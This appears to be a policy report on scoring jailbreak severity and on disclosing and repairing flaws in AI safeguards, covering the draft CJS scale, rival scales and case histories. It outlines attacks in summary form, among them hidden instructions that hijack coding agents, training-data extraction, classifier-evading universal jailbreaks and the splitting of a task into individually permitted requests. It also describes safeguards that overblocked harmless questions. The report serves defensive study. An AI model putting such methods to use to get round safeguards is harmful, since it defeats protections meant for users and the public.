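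Vetting can also help a developer tell testers from attackers, but it doesn't replace a safe harbour. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals models with fewer safeguards, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for the tier that covers defensive work, but only organisations can apply for the tier that adds authorised penetration testing. A newcomer who has found their first jailbreak would qualify for neither, and testing a model with some safeguards removed could hardly show whether the public version's safeguards work.

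No company can bind a prosecutor or another company, so some of these gaps need legislation. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none had a safe harbour for security research done with the help of AI. The bills regulate developers and place no duties on researchers, but they could still affect researchers. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That duty would give developers another reason to suspend any account that appears to belong to an attacker, even if its owner is an honest tester.

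## How can the severity of a jailbreak be measured?

In June, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious a finding by Amazon's researchers was. Anthropic saw it as routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, while officials saw it as a way to reach the dangerous skills of Mythos. They had no agreed scale for settling the disagreement. When the controls ended, Anthropic said the lack of a standard left developers unsure which jailbreaks to fix first and governments unsure when to act. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think-tank paper published four days earlier, makes the similar point that the severity of the bypass was still unresolved when a widely used model went offline.

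For about two decades, software security has had a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. An analyst answers fixed questions about the attack, such as whether it works over the internet, whether it needs a password and whether a victim has to click on something. Other questions ask how far an attacker can read data, change it or shut the system down. A published method turns the answers into a score, and a score of 9 or higher is critical. Two people who disagree about a score can compare their answers to find the source of the disagreement.

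In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), citing CVSS as a precedent. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

### The four scores

Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
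| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

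Capability gain depends partly on how reliable the answers are. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, someone with expertise has to pick them out. This lowers the capability gain score, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was meant to replace.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak could speed up expert hackers and still be nearly useless to those who don't know how to get a model to comply after dozens of failed attempts.

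A jailbreak's discoverability can change even if the technique stays the same. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes levels that run from jailbreaks that take specialist work to find and are reported confidentially, through those a standard red-team effort would find, to those already public. Publishing a secret jailbreak therefore raises its discoverability score, which gives the developer an argument for asking researchers to delay publication.

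### From scores to a level

Let G be the score for capability gain, B for breadth, W for ease of weaponisation and D for discoverability. The total is:

S = G + B + W + D if G is above 0, and S = 0 if G is 0

The total determines the initial level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

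Adding the scores makes sense if each works roughly like a logarithm. The harm from a jailbreak is roughly the product of how much it helps each attacker and how many attackers can use it, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the match is loose. A product is also zero whenever one factor is zero, which isn't true of a sum, so there is good reason to have a separate rule for jailbreaks that give an attacker nothing new.

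However, the rule means that a small change in capability gain can change the level sharply. Suppose a jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective on many tasks. It is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but if the gain is 1, the other three scores also count and the level could jump by more than one step. Deciding whether a small gain is really zero can therefore have the largest effect on the level, even though it is the least certain judgement.

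Staff may raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software
- no repair is likely soon, because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unfixed flaws

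The first reason makes up for a weakness in the sum, which is that a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0 for breadth, even if that vulnerability is in half the world's servers.

However, the ban on lowering a level could discourage caution. A developer with only a few hours to judge a report may want to assume the worst and correct the level after testing. Under the draft, a high initial level would become a minimum, so the developer has some reason to start low and raise the level later.

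### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the importance of timing with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used Java software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw. No other tool or model can do so at the time, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe.

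In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw as in the first two. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

A CJS level describes how much a jailbroken model adds to what attackers already have, so it means little without a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. CVSS base scores are different because they describe the flaw in the software. Log4Shell got the maximum base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it, because an unpatched server is as easy to break into as it was then.

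According to Mitchell, Anthropic also gives the example of a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which it rates CJS-4. At the other end of the scale, it gives a rating of CJS-0 to an example of SQL injection, a standard way of attacking databases, taken from common tutorials.

### Two ways to score the Amazon finding

Anthropic's public account of the Amazon finding doesn't give it a CJS level. The scores here are an unofficial application of the draft's rules.

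According to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same work. If so, the capability gain is 0, and the scoring ends at this first step with a rating of CJS-0.

The officials think the bypass unlocked capabilities in Mythos that other models can't match. If they are right, the capability gain would be high, perhaps the maximum of 4. Breadth would be above 0 because the request reportedly worked on several programs, and it would be high if the same wording also unlocked other kinds of attack. Ease of weaponisation would probably also be fairly high because the request was so ordinary, though the researchers' manual work counts against a top score.

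Discoverability is hard to score because two of the draft's criteria conflict. The technique was simple enough for other people to find by chance, which suggests a full score. But at first Amazon shared it only with Anthropic and the government, and under the draft the score drops to 0 when a trusted finder keeps a technique confidential. If all four scores were high, the finding would be CJS-4.

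If the two sides had used the scale in June, they could still have disagreed about capability gain, but they would have been disagreeing about a question they could test. Officials have given no public example of a gain, so CJS-0 is the better-supported score.

One of Moussouris's arguments in Anthropic's defence was that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. That could support a higher severity level, because the lack of a near-term repair is one of the listed reasons for raising a level. It is unclear whether that reason applies once a capability gain of 0 has ended the scoring, but it probably shouldn't, because being unfixable doesn't make a harmless behaviour dangerous. Anthropic's later repair also weakens her argument.

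### What it takes to measure capability gain

A fair comparison with weaker models requires equal tools, equal numbers of attempts, and experts who can judge whether the output would save time for an expert.

A large gain takes few attempts to detect. Suppose Opus 4.8 finds 10% of a set of hard vulnerabilities and a jailbroken Fable 5 finds 66%. About ten independent attempts on each model would usually be enough to show a difference. If Fable 5 finds 12%, testers would need about 3,800 attempts on each. (Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.) Testers can therefore quickly rule out a huge gain but will struggle to show that the gain is zero, the score with the greatest consequences under the draft. In practice, a score of 0 will have to mean that testers found no gain worth worrying about.

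The developer also has an interest in the result. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that a scale owned by the companies whose models it covers will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor's own scoring system. Its author helped found a rival project, so he isn't a neutral critic, but the concern is reasonable. A CJS-0 rating with no list of models, tools and attempts would be hard to trust, whoever assigned it.

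### The moving baseline

There is a good argument for measuring a jailbreak's severity against what current tools can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. A fixed standard would still treat an answer as dangerous long after defenders had started using free tools to get the same result.

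But developers can quickly raise the baseline themselves by releasing stronger models. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 by almost 80 percentage points. Anthropic reports that the newer Opus 5 succeeds in 52.4% of trials, which cuts Mythos 5's lead to 36 points. By that measure, a jailbreak that gave full access to Mythos 5's skills would now add less than half as much as it would have in June.

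That assumes attackers can use all of Opus 5's skill, but Opus 5 has its own cyber safeguards. Anthropic's definition of the baseline includes "publicly deployed resources", which leaves open whether an already jailbroken rival model, such as GPT-5.5, should count. If it does, one company's weak safeguards lower the measured severity of jailbreaks at every other company.

A more serious problem is that jailbreaks with low capability gain can still add up to a large danger. If ten companies' models will all help with the same attack after a little persuasion, a jailbreak of any one of them adds almost nothing, and each company can rate its own as informational. Attackers are still much better off than if all ten models refused. CJS is a reasonable way to decide how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak, but it measures only what that jailbreak adds, and a government also needs some measure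 of the total danger across the market.

### What CVSS's history suggests

Resilient Cyber argues that organisations relied too heavily on CVSS scores, which measure how bad a flaw could be but not whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since stopped basing federal repair requirements on CVSS and adopted a decision framework called SSVC. EPSS, another system, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations using EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

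CJS has a similar gap, since none of its axes records whether anyone is using a jailbreak in real attacks. Anthropic evidently considers this important, because it mentions active use in its example of a jailbreak that needs an immediate response. The simplest fix would be to add active use to the listed reasons for raising a level.

Resilient Cyber also argues that scores should reflect where a model is deployed, because jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot is less dangerous than jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's servers. Deployment matters most when an attacker hijacks someone else's AI agent, and less for the misuse that CJS covers, because those attackers typically use their own accounts and can connect the model to whatever tools they like.

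### Rival scales

CNAS also proposes four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly match CJS's breadth, capability gain and discoverability, although universality extends beyond cybersecurity to jailbreaks that work across several domains. The fourth, depth, separates jailbreaks that work for a single question from those that last through a conversation or a long agent task. CJS doesn't score depth separately. Depth would describe UK AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5, which worked well on single questions but unreliably on long tasks. CNAS doesn't attach numbers to its axes, so two assessors could agree on all four and still disagree about overall severity.

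The bug bounty programme 0DIN has a numerical score called JEF. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula:

JEF = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models it affects. R is the share of subjects it works on, and F is the average quality of the output. In an example from 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, which adds 2.55 points to its score. If it also worked on half the subjects and had an average output quality of 0.8 (both invented figures), it would score 6.45 out of 10.

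JEF is easier to calculate than CJS because it doesn't require measuring capability gain, but it can rank jailbreaks in the opposite order. A jailbreak that works on every tested model gets 4 points for reach alone, even if its answers add nothing to a public tutorial. In a test covering five vendors and ten models, a jailbreak that unlocks everything Mythos can do can't score above 6.65 if it works only on Fable 5. JEF may suit a bounty programme that ranks techniques across the industry, but it would have been a poor guide to whether Fable 5 should stay online.

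Resilient Cyber's author helped found the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project run by OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 when he wrote. It covers AI flaws in general, including poisoned training data and misaligned agents, and its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS and the National Security Agency. He would like Anthropic's work to merge with an existing effort such as AIVSS, so that companies and regulators don't each use their own scale.

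### Use since July

Anthropic used the CJS axes unchanged in its September system card for Fable 5.1. It reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, which doesn't rule out jailbreaks at CJS-3 or below. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is easy to find, easy to weaponise and universal on a model with a high capability gain, so a universal jailbreak that took experts months to find might not qualify.

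The same system card shows that deciding whether requests violate policy is different from measuring how severe a jailbreak is. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate jailbreaks, though it never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic concluded that one candidate was permitted repair work and that the other ten split a task into requests its policy allows individually. To score those ten on the CJS scale, Anthropic would also have to consider whether the combined results gave an attacker anything that other tools didn't.

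Other developers don't appear to have published CJS levels. OpenAI used its own criteria to judge jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, which it also released in September.

Anthropic now allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code with Fable 5.1, but not in compiled programs, because it considers searching those more typical of attackers. Amazon's researchers would probably no longer need a bypass to get their code reviewed, although Fable 5.1 is still meant to refuse to write exploits.

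## Does disclosure get flaws fixed?

Software vendors fix most of the flaws that outsiders report, and there is fairly good evidence that they do so faster when the finder has published the flaw or set a date for publishing it. For AI safeguards, the only evidence is from individual cases, and their outcomes vary a lot depending on who reported the flaw and what kind it was.

### Publication and software patches

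In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to study how disclosure affected patching speed. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that publishing a flaw at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 2010 journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, reports a nearly identical increase of almost two and a half times.

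The 137% describes the chance that a vendor who hasn't yet released a patch will do so at a given moment. If that chance were constant, multiplying it by 2.37 would divide the average wait by 2.37. Let T be the average wait in days without disclosure. A saving of 29 days then implies:

T − T/2.37 = 29, so T ≈ 50

On these assumptions, publication cuts the average wait for a patch from about 50 days to about 21. Vendors don't patch at a constant rate, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

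The team also found that vendors were slower to fix flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors, or that vendors found its analysis of a flaw useful. Either explanation would mean that the speed of a fix depends on who reports the flaw as well as on the threat of publicity.

The effect of disclosure is hard to separate from the kind of flaw that people choose to disclose. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the team's data from 2001 to 2003 and found that published flaws went unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. The blog attributes this to finders, who tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and to vendors, who fix those first. But after adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35%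 longer than those for published ones, or 63% longer in a later model.

That conclusion seems to be backwards. In the type of model the blog used, a positive coefficient means that the patch tends to arrive sooner, and the average coefficient for private reporting was positive. The 35% would then mean that vendors patched privately reported flaws at a higher rate. The effect also reverses over time. For a flaw of average severity, the blog's first model implies that vendors patched private reports at about 2.8 times the rate of published ones in 2001, but only about 0.7 times in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly. The original study is the better evidence, but the reanalysis is a good reason not to assume the 137% figure would hold for other products twenty years later.

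Publishing working attack code may have a different effect from publishing a description of the flaw. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 exploited vulnerabilities and found that releasing exploits before a patch exists does not create a sense of urgency among companies, according to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020). Kenna sells tools for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the press release doesn't make clear whether "companies" means the vendors who write patches or the customers who install them. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that publishing a working attack will lead to a faster fix.

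### What a deadline adds

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, has the longest public record of setting deadlines for vendors. Before that, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes then took over six months, and some reported flaws were never fixed. The team now gives a vendor 90 days, plus up to 14 more if a patch is nearly ready, and then publishes the details whether or not a fix exists.

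By July 2025, the team had set this deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 without a patch. According to Schoen (2022), a member of the team, vendors had fixed 93.4% of the 376 flaws reported from 2019 to 2021 and declined to fix 3.7%. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Vendors differed widely. Linux developers averaged 25 days and Oracle 109, though Oracle's figure comes from only seven flaws.

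This is not a controlled experiment, so vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Schoen also warns that vendors may act more quickly on his team's reports than on most, because they trust the reports and know the team will publish. Project Zero admits that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the benefit may come at the expense of other researchers.

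Vendors, even Google, sometimes miss the deadline. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public tracker listed 46 reports from that year whose 90 days had run out. Vendors had fixed 37 on time and three in the following two weeks. Six were still open, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. Project Zero's list for the previous year shows that three flaws in BigWave, a video component of Google's phones, each took about 200 days to fix.

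Jailbreaks differ from these flaws in two ways that affect deadlines. Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw gives attackers little help, because it is usually only one part of an attack and they still have to build the rest. A jailbreak can be useful as soon as someone copies it, so publishing one unfixed after a missed deadline could do more harm. But AI developers run most of their strongest models on their own servers, so they can fix those models without waiting for users to install anything. Schoen's data on 75 flaws in open-source browsers show how much time this could save. Writing a public patch took 8.8 days on average, and releasing it to users took another 37.3 days.

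### Private reports about AI systems

Some early AI researchers copied the software procedure closely. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. The researchers discovered it on 11 July 2023 and recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. They told OpenAI on 30 August, allowed 90 days for a repair and then published. Several other people had noticed the odd behaviour in early August and discussed it in public without realising that the output was training data, so the 90 days of confidentiality did more to keep the explanation secret than the method.

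Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had a clearer success with *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They showed that a customer could work out part of a model's weights from the numbers its API returned, and for under $20 they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models. They told every service they knew to be vulnerable, and got OpenAI's permission before extracting the weights. By the time they published in March 2024, OpenAI and Google had both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they probably had little trouble getting those companies to listen.

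Government institutes have had quick results too. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. By combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, CAISI could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its biology safeguards that summer, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes and to others with classifier training or stricter enforcement. OpenAI did not give dates for each of these reports and repairs, so it is unclear whether the other fixes were as quick.

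In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a finding almost every day, mostly about coding assistants that an attacker could hijack with hidden instructions. Some companies had fixed the flaws by then. Microsoft received his report about GitHub Copilot at the end of June and released a fix in August. Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Code within about two weeks. But Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had known about serious flaws since April and had not told him of a fix after more than 120 days. Windsurf acknowledged his report from late May, then stopped answering his questions.

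Rehberger's series is especially useful because he published the failures as well as the successes. However, it covers only the targets he chose, and the flaws exposed the products' users to attack. Companies have paid for reports of such flaws for years. Fixing a narrow jailbreak instead protects other people from the developer's own customers, and most reward programmes exclude reports of these jailbreaks.

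### When the complaint is public

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a safeguard failure that was public from the start. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to remove or shrink their clothes. They did not need a sophisticated jailbreak. Victims and journalists complained in the first days of January. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not repair the safeguard.

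Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Two days later X said it had stopped Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot afterwards still got sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people had not consented. Public pressure had led X to announce two changes within about two weeks, but neither had fixed the flaw.

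Anthropic reacted faster to public complaints about Fable 5's hidden restrictions on AI research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes an intense backlash, and says Anthropic replaced the hidden restrictions with a visible downgrade late the next evening. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* welcomed the quick change but said it did not fully restore trust. This fix was much easier than finding a way to block an unwanted behaviour, because Anthropic only had to reverse its own decision.

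The cases with the clearest dates look like this:

| Case | Route | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT training data | Private report with a 90-day deadline | 30 August 2023 | Partial filter after publication | November 2023 |
| Part of model weights | Private report to the companies | Before March 2024 | Before publication | March 2024 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Government institute | July 2025 | Within one business day | September 2025 |
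| GitHub Copilot | Independent researcher | June 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Devin | Independent researcher | April 2025 | No known fix at publication | August 2025 |
| Grok image editing | Public complaints, then regulators | Early January 2026 | Partly, from 9 January 2026 | Public from the start |
| Fable 5 cyber bypass | Customer, then US officials | By 11 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Only in outline |

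CAISI got the fastest result, but that doesn't show that institute reports always work best. The flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were partly conventional software errors, which engineers can often correct in a day. Anthropic, by contrast, had to train a classifier for Fable 5 and persuade the government to accept it. There are far too few public cases to compare fairly how similar developers respond to the same kind of flaw when it's reported by different routes.

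Independent researchers had the most uneven results. Microsoft and Anthropic, which have large security teams, fixed the flaws Rehberger found, but smaller companies left some unfixed. His decision to publish may have helped with the companies already working on a fix, but it evidently did not get every company to act before August.

### Why the public record is a biased sample

Published cases are not a random sample of reports. Developers like to describe flaws they have fixed, and careful researchers hesitate to publish ones that still work. Both habits make disclosure look more effective than it is. Suppose that a developer fixes a fraction p of the flaws people report, and that the public hears about a fraction a of the fixed flaws and a fraction b of the unfixed ones. The share of publicly known flaws that have a fix is then:

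pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose developers repair half of all flaws, and 80% of the repaired flaws but only 20% of the unrepaired ones become public. The public would then see a repair rate of 80% when the true rate was 50%. The public record can also understate the repair rate. Anthropic's biology bounty requires participants to keep even repaired jailbreaks secret, so some successful reports never enter the record. Journalists also have more reason to cover a dramatic failure than a repair.

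The evidence also leaves out flaws that are never reported to developers. Someone who expects to be banned or ignored may keep a jailbreak to themselves or post it anonymously. Project Zero can calculate a repair rate because it lists every report it makes, including the ones vendors ignore. No AI developer appears to publish a comparable list of jailbreak reports, or even how many it receives and how long it takes to deal with them.

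The AI cases do show that reports can lead to repairs, sometimes within days. They can't show how often this happens.

### What Anthropic changed in Fable 5

The Fable 5 repair is unusually well documented for a safeguard against misuse. Anthropic kept the underlying model and trained an improved safety classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. A blocked user may therefore get much the same answer from the weaker model, unless its safeguards also stop the request. The repair makes more sense as a way to keep people from using the same method to reach Fable 5's greater skills.

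Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much they varied. If the testers mostly repeated the wording in Amazon's paper, the 99% figure shows only that the classifier has learned that wording. It would be much stronger evidence that the flaw is fixed if they tried many kinds of code and many ways of asking for a repair.

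CAISI's verdict that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" is public only in Anthropic's words. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) applied it to the new safeguards, but Anthropic had also reported it for the old ones, which Amazon's researchers got past. The verdict is reassuring about the system as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the repair improved the safeguards.

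Programmers faced more false positives in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no rate. Even a very low rate could affect many people, because harmless coding requests are far more common than attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send ten million coding requests and 100 are attempts to misuse the bypass. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless requests would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary requests. Each false positive does much less harm than a successful attack, particularly when Opus 4.8 can do the job instead. But if the bypass gave attackers nothing new, as Anthropic maintains, even a small burden on programmers is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

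The repair also took Anthropic nearly three weeks, even though the company was well staffed. In the month before launch, it had moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards. A smaller developer that received the same report might take much longer or settle for a cruder block.

### Blocking a technique or closing a class

A developer can block a reported prompt without fixing the weakness that made it work. After extracting training data from ChatGPT, Nasr and his co-authors wrote in a blog post that their prompt would be easy to block. The underlying problem, they said, was that the model had memorised private text and could be pushed into repeating it. OpenAI began filtering similar prompts, but in January 2024 researchers at Dropbox reported that a slight variation still extracted training data, and OpenAI had to widen the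 filter.

The change to the APIs that Carlini's team had attacked was more fundamental. Their method needed precise numerical information about the model's possible next words, so restricting that information can hinder many versions of the attack at once, including ones that nobody has written yet. Carlini and colleagues say only that the defences make the attack more difficult. Someone could still find another source of the same information.

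Blocking a whole class of jailbreaks is harder, because attackers use ordinary language, which developers can't withhold from users. Developers can still target the mechanism behind an attack. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from Anthropic's early classifiers, Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to address the underlying kind of weakness. The classifier that reads questions and answers together was a similar repair. Such repairs may still leave related jailbreaks possible. UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 like the ones OpenAI had just blocked.

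Anthropic's July classifier probably falls somewhere between these examples. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour that Amazon's researchers elicited, which is broader than a list of forbidden phrases. But the 99% figure applies to "the specific technique", and Anthropic gives no success rate for related ones. An outside team could measure how well the classifier blocks these by writing new variations after it was finished and running them against the old and new versions. If the new version stopped the original prompt but let most of the variations through, Anthropic would not have fixed the underlying flaw.

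Easy code would not be enough for this test either, because a classifier could block simple repair requests but miss the hard ones that matter.

### Repairs that loosen a safeguard

Users also report the opposite problem, safeguards that block too much. Understanding AI gives the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict Fable 5's filters were at launch. Anthropic chose strict filters because it judged that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

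Anthropic released the revised classifier on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. It had first rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Staff then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally responded to dangerous research.

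Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and health workers can get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic concedes that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic had also loosened its cybersecurity restrictions by September, when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Its staff had spent part of June training a classifier to block a jailbreak that gave very similar help. A "fixed" jailbreak can therefore become permitted use within three months. This doesn't prove that the June fix was a mistake, because other models had since improved and Anthropic had learned more about how people used Fable 5.

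Loosening a safeguard can also undo an earlier repair. If new training examples teach a classifier that a certain kind of request is harmless, an old jailbreak that imitates such requests may start working again. Anthropic gave no figures on how old jailbreaks perform against the revised biology classifier. Users will probably notice if it still blocks too many harmless questions, because they see the block and can complain. But only the people who try an old jailbreak will see that it works again, and some of them don't intend to report it.

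## Why did a call to officials achieve what a report to the developer did not?

Amazon's report to Anthropic had very little time to work. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Jassy raised the bypass with the White House on 11 June. Even if Amazon had found and reported the bypass on launch day, Anthropic would have had about two days to respond, compared with the 90 days Project Zero allows software vendors. Nobody can show that private disclosure failed here, because it had barely begun when officials heard about the flaw.

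It's also unclear how much of what followed was due to the call. According to Axios, the administration had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a different matter. Still, the call turned a technical finding into a confrontation with the government within a day, which the private report had not done.

### Was it a competitor's escalation?

Amazon competes with Anthropic by building its own models and selling those of other developers through Bedrock, its cloud service for AI. But it also profits when Anthropic does well. GeekWire puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion since 2023, with plans for as much as $20 billion more. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, gives $8 billion and up to $25 billion more. Both total $33 billion, so the two accounts probably differ only in how much of the new money they count as already paid.

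Roytburg also reports that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic, presumably because Amazon's stake had gained value. Anthropic is a huge customer too, having agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. AWS sold access to Fable 5, so the shutdown took a product away from Amazon's own customers.

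Some analysts suspect a commercial motive anyway. David Linthicum, who follows the cloud industry, told Roytburg that Amazon will often see Anthropic as the enemy. Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group argued that Amazon is losing the race to build the best models, so it doesn't suffer much if the leader has a setback. These are opinions about Amazon's incentives, and there is no direct public evidence, such as a message or a witness, that Jassy spoke up to hurt a rival.

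The reported facts fit sincere concern at least as well. Amazon told Anthropic first, officials suggested that Jassy take the matter to Bessent, and he told Bessent that other labs' models worried him too. Most of this account comes from people close to Amazon. Herrera and Nolan think Jassy almost certainly knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the administration, but they say it is unclear whether he expected export controls. One Amazon engineer told them colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched".

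Amazon wasn't the only company to call officials. Nobody has named the others, but if some were Anthropic's direct rivals, "a competitor's escalation" might describe their calls better than it describes Jassy's.

The National Security Agency (NSA) may also have wanted controls before any company called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* repeats that report and treats Amazon's finding as the final trigger. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. That calls for some caution, since the story makes Amazon look less responsible for the shutdown. The White House's statement to Axios about the earlier threat gives the story some independent support, but it doesn't confirm the detail about the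 NSA.

Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it is also a large investor and distributor, and it passed on a real finding to a government that was already considering action. "A competitor's escalation" is therefore a misleading description of the episode.

### The earlier disputes

The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over military use of the company's models. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic went to court, and a judge issued a preliminary injunction against the sanctions.

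The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed briefs opposing those sanctions, calls them retaliation and sees the export controls as the next step. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he couldn't tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extremely hawkish about security (Nolan quotes his post). According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he found it baffling that an administration willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China would cut off close allies from Anthropic's models.

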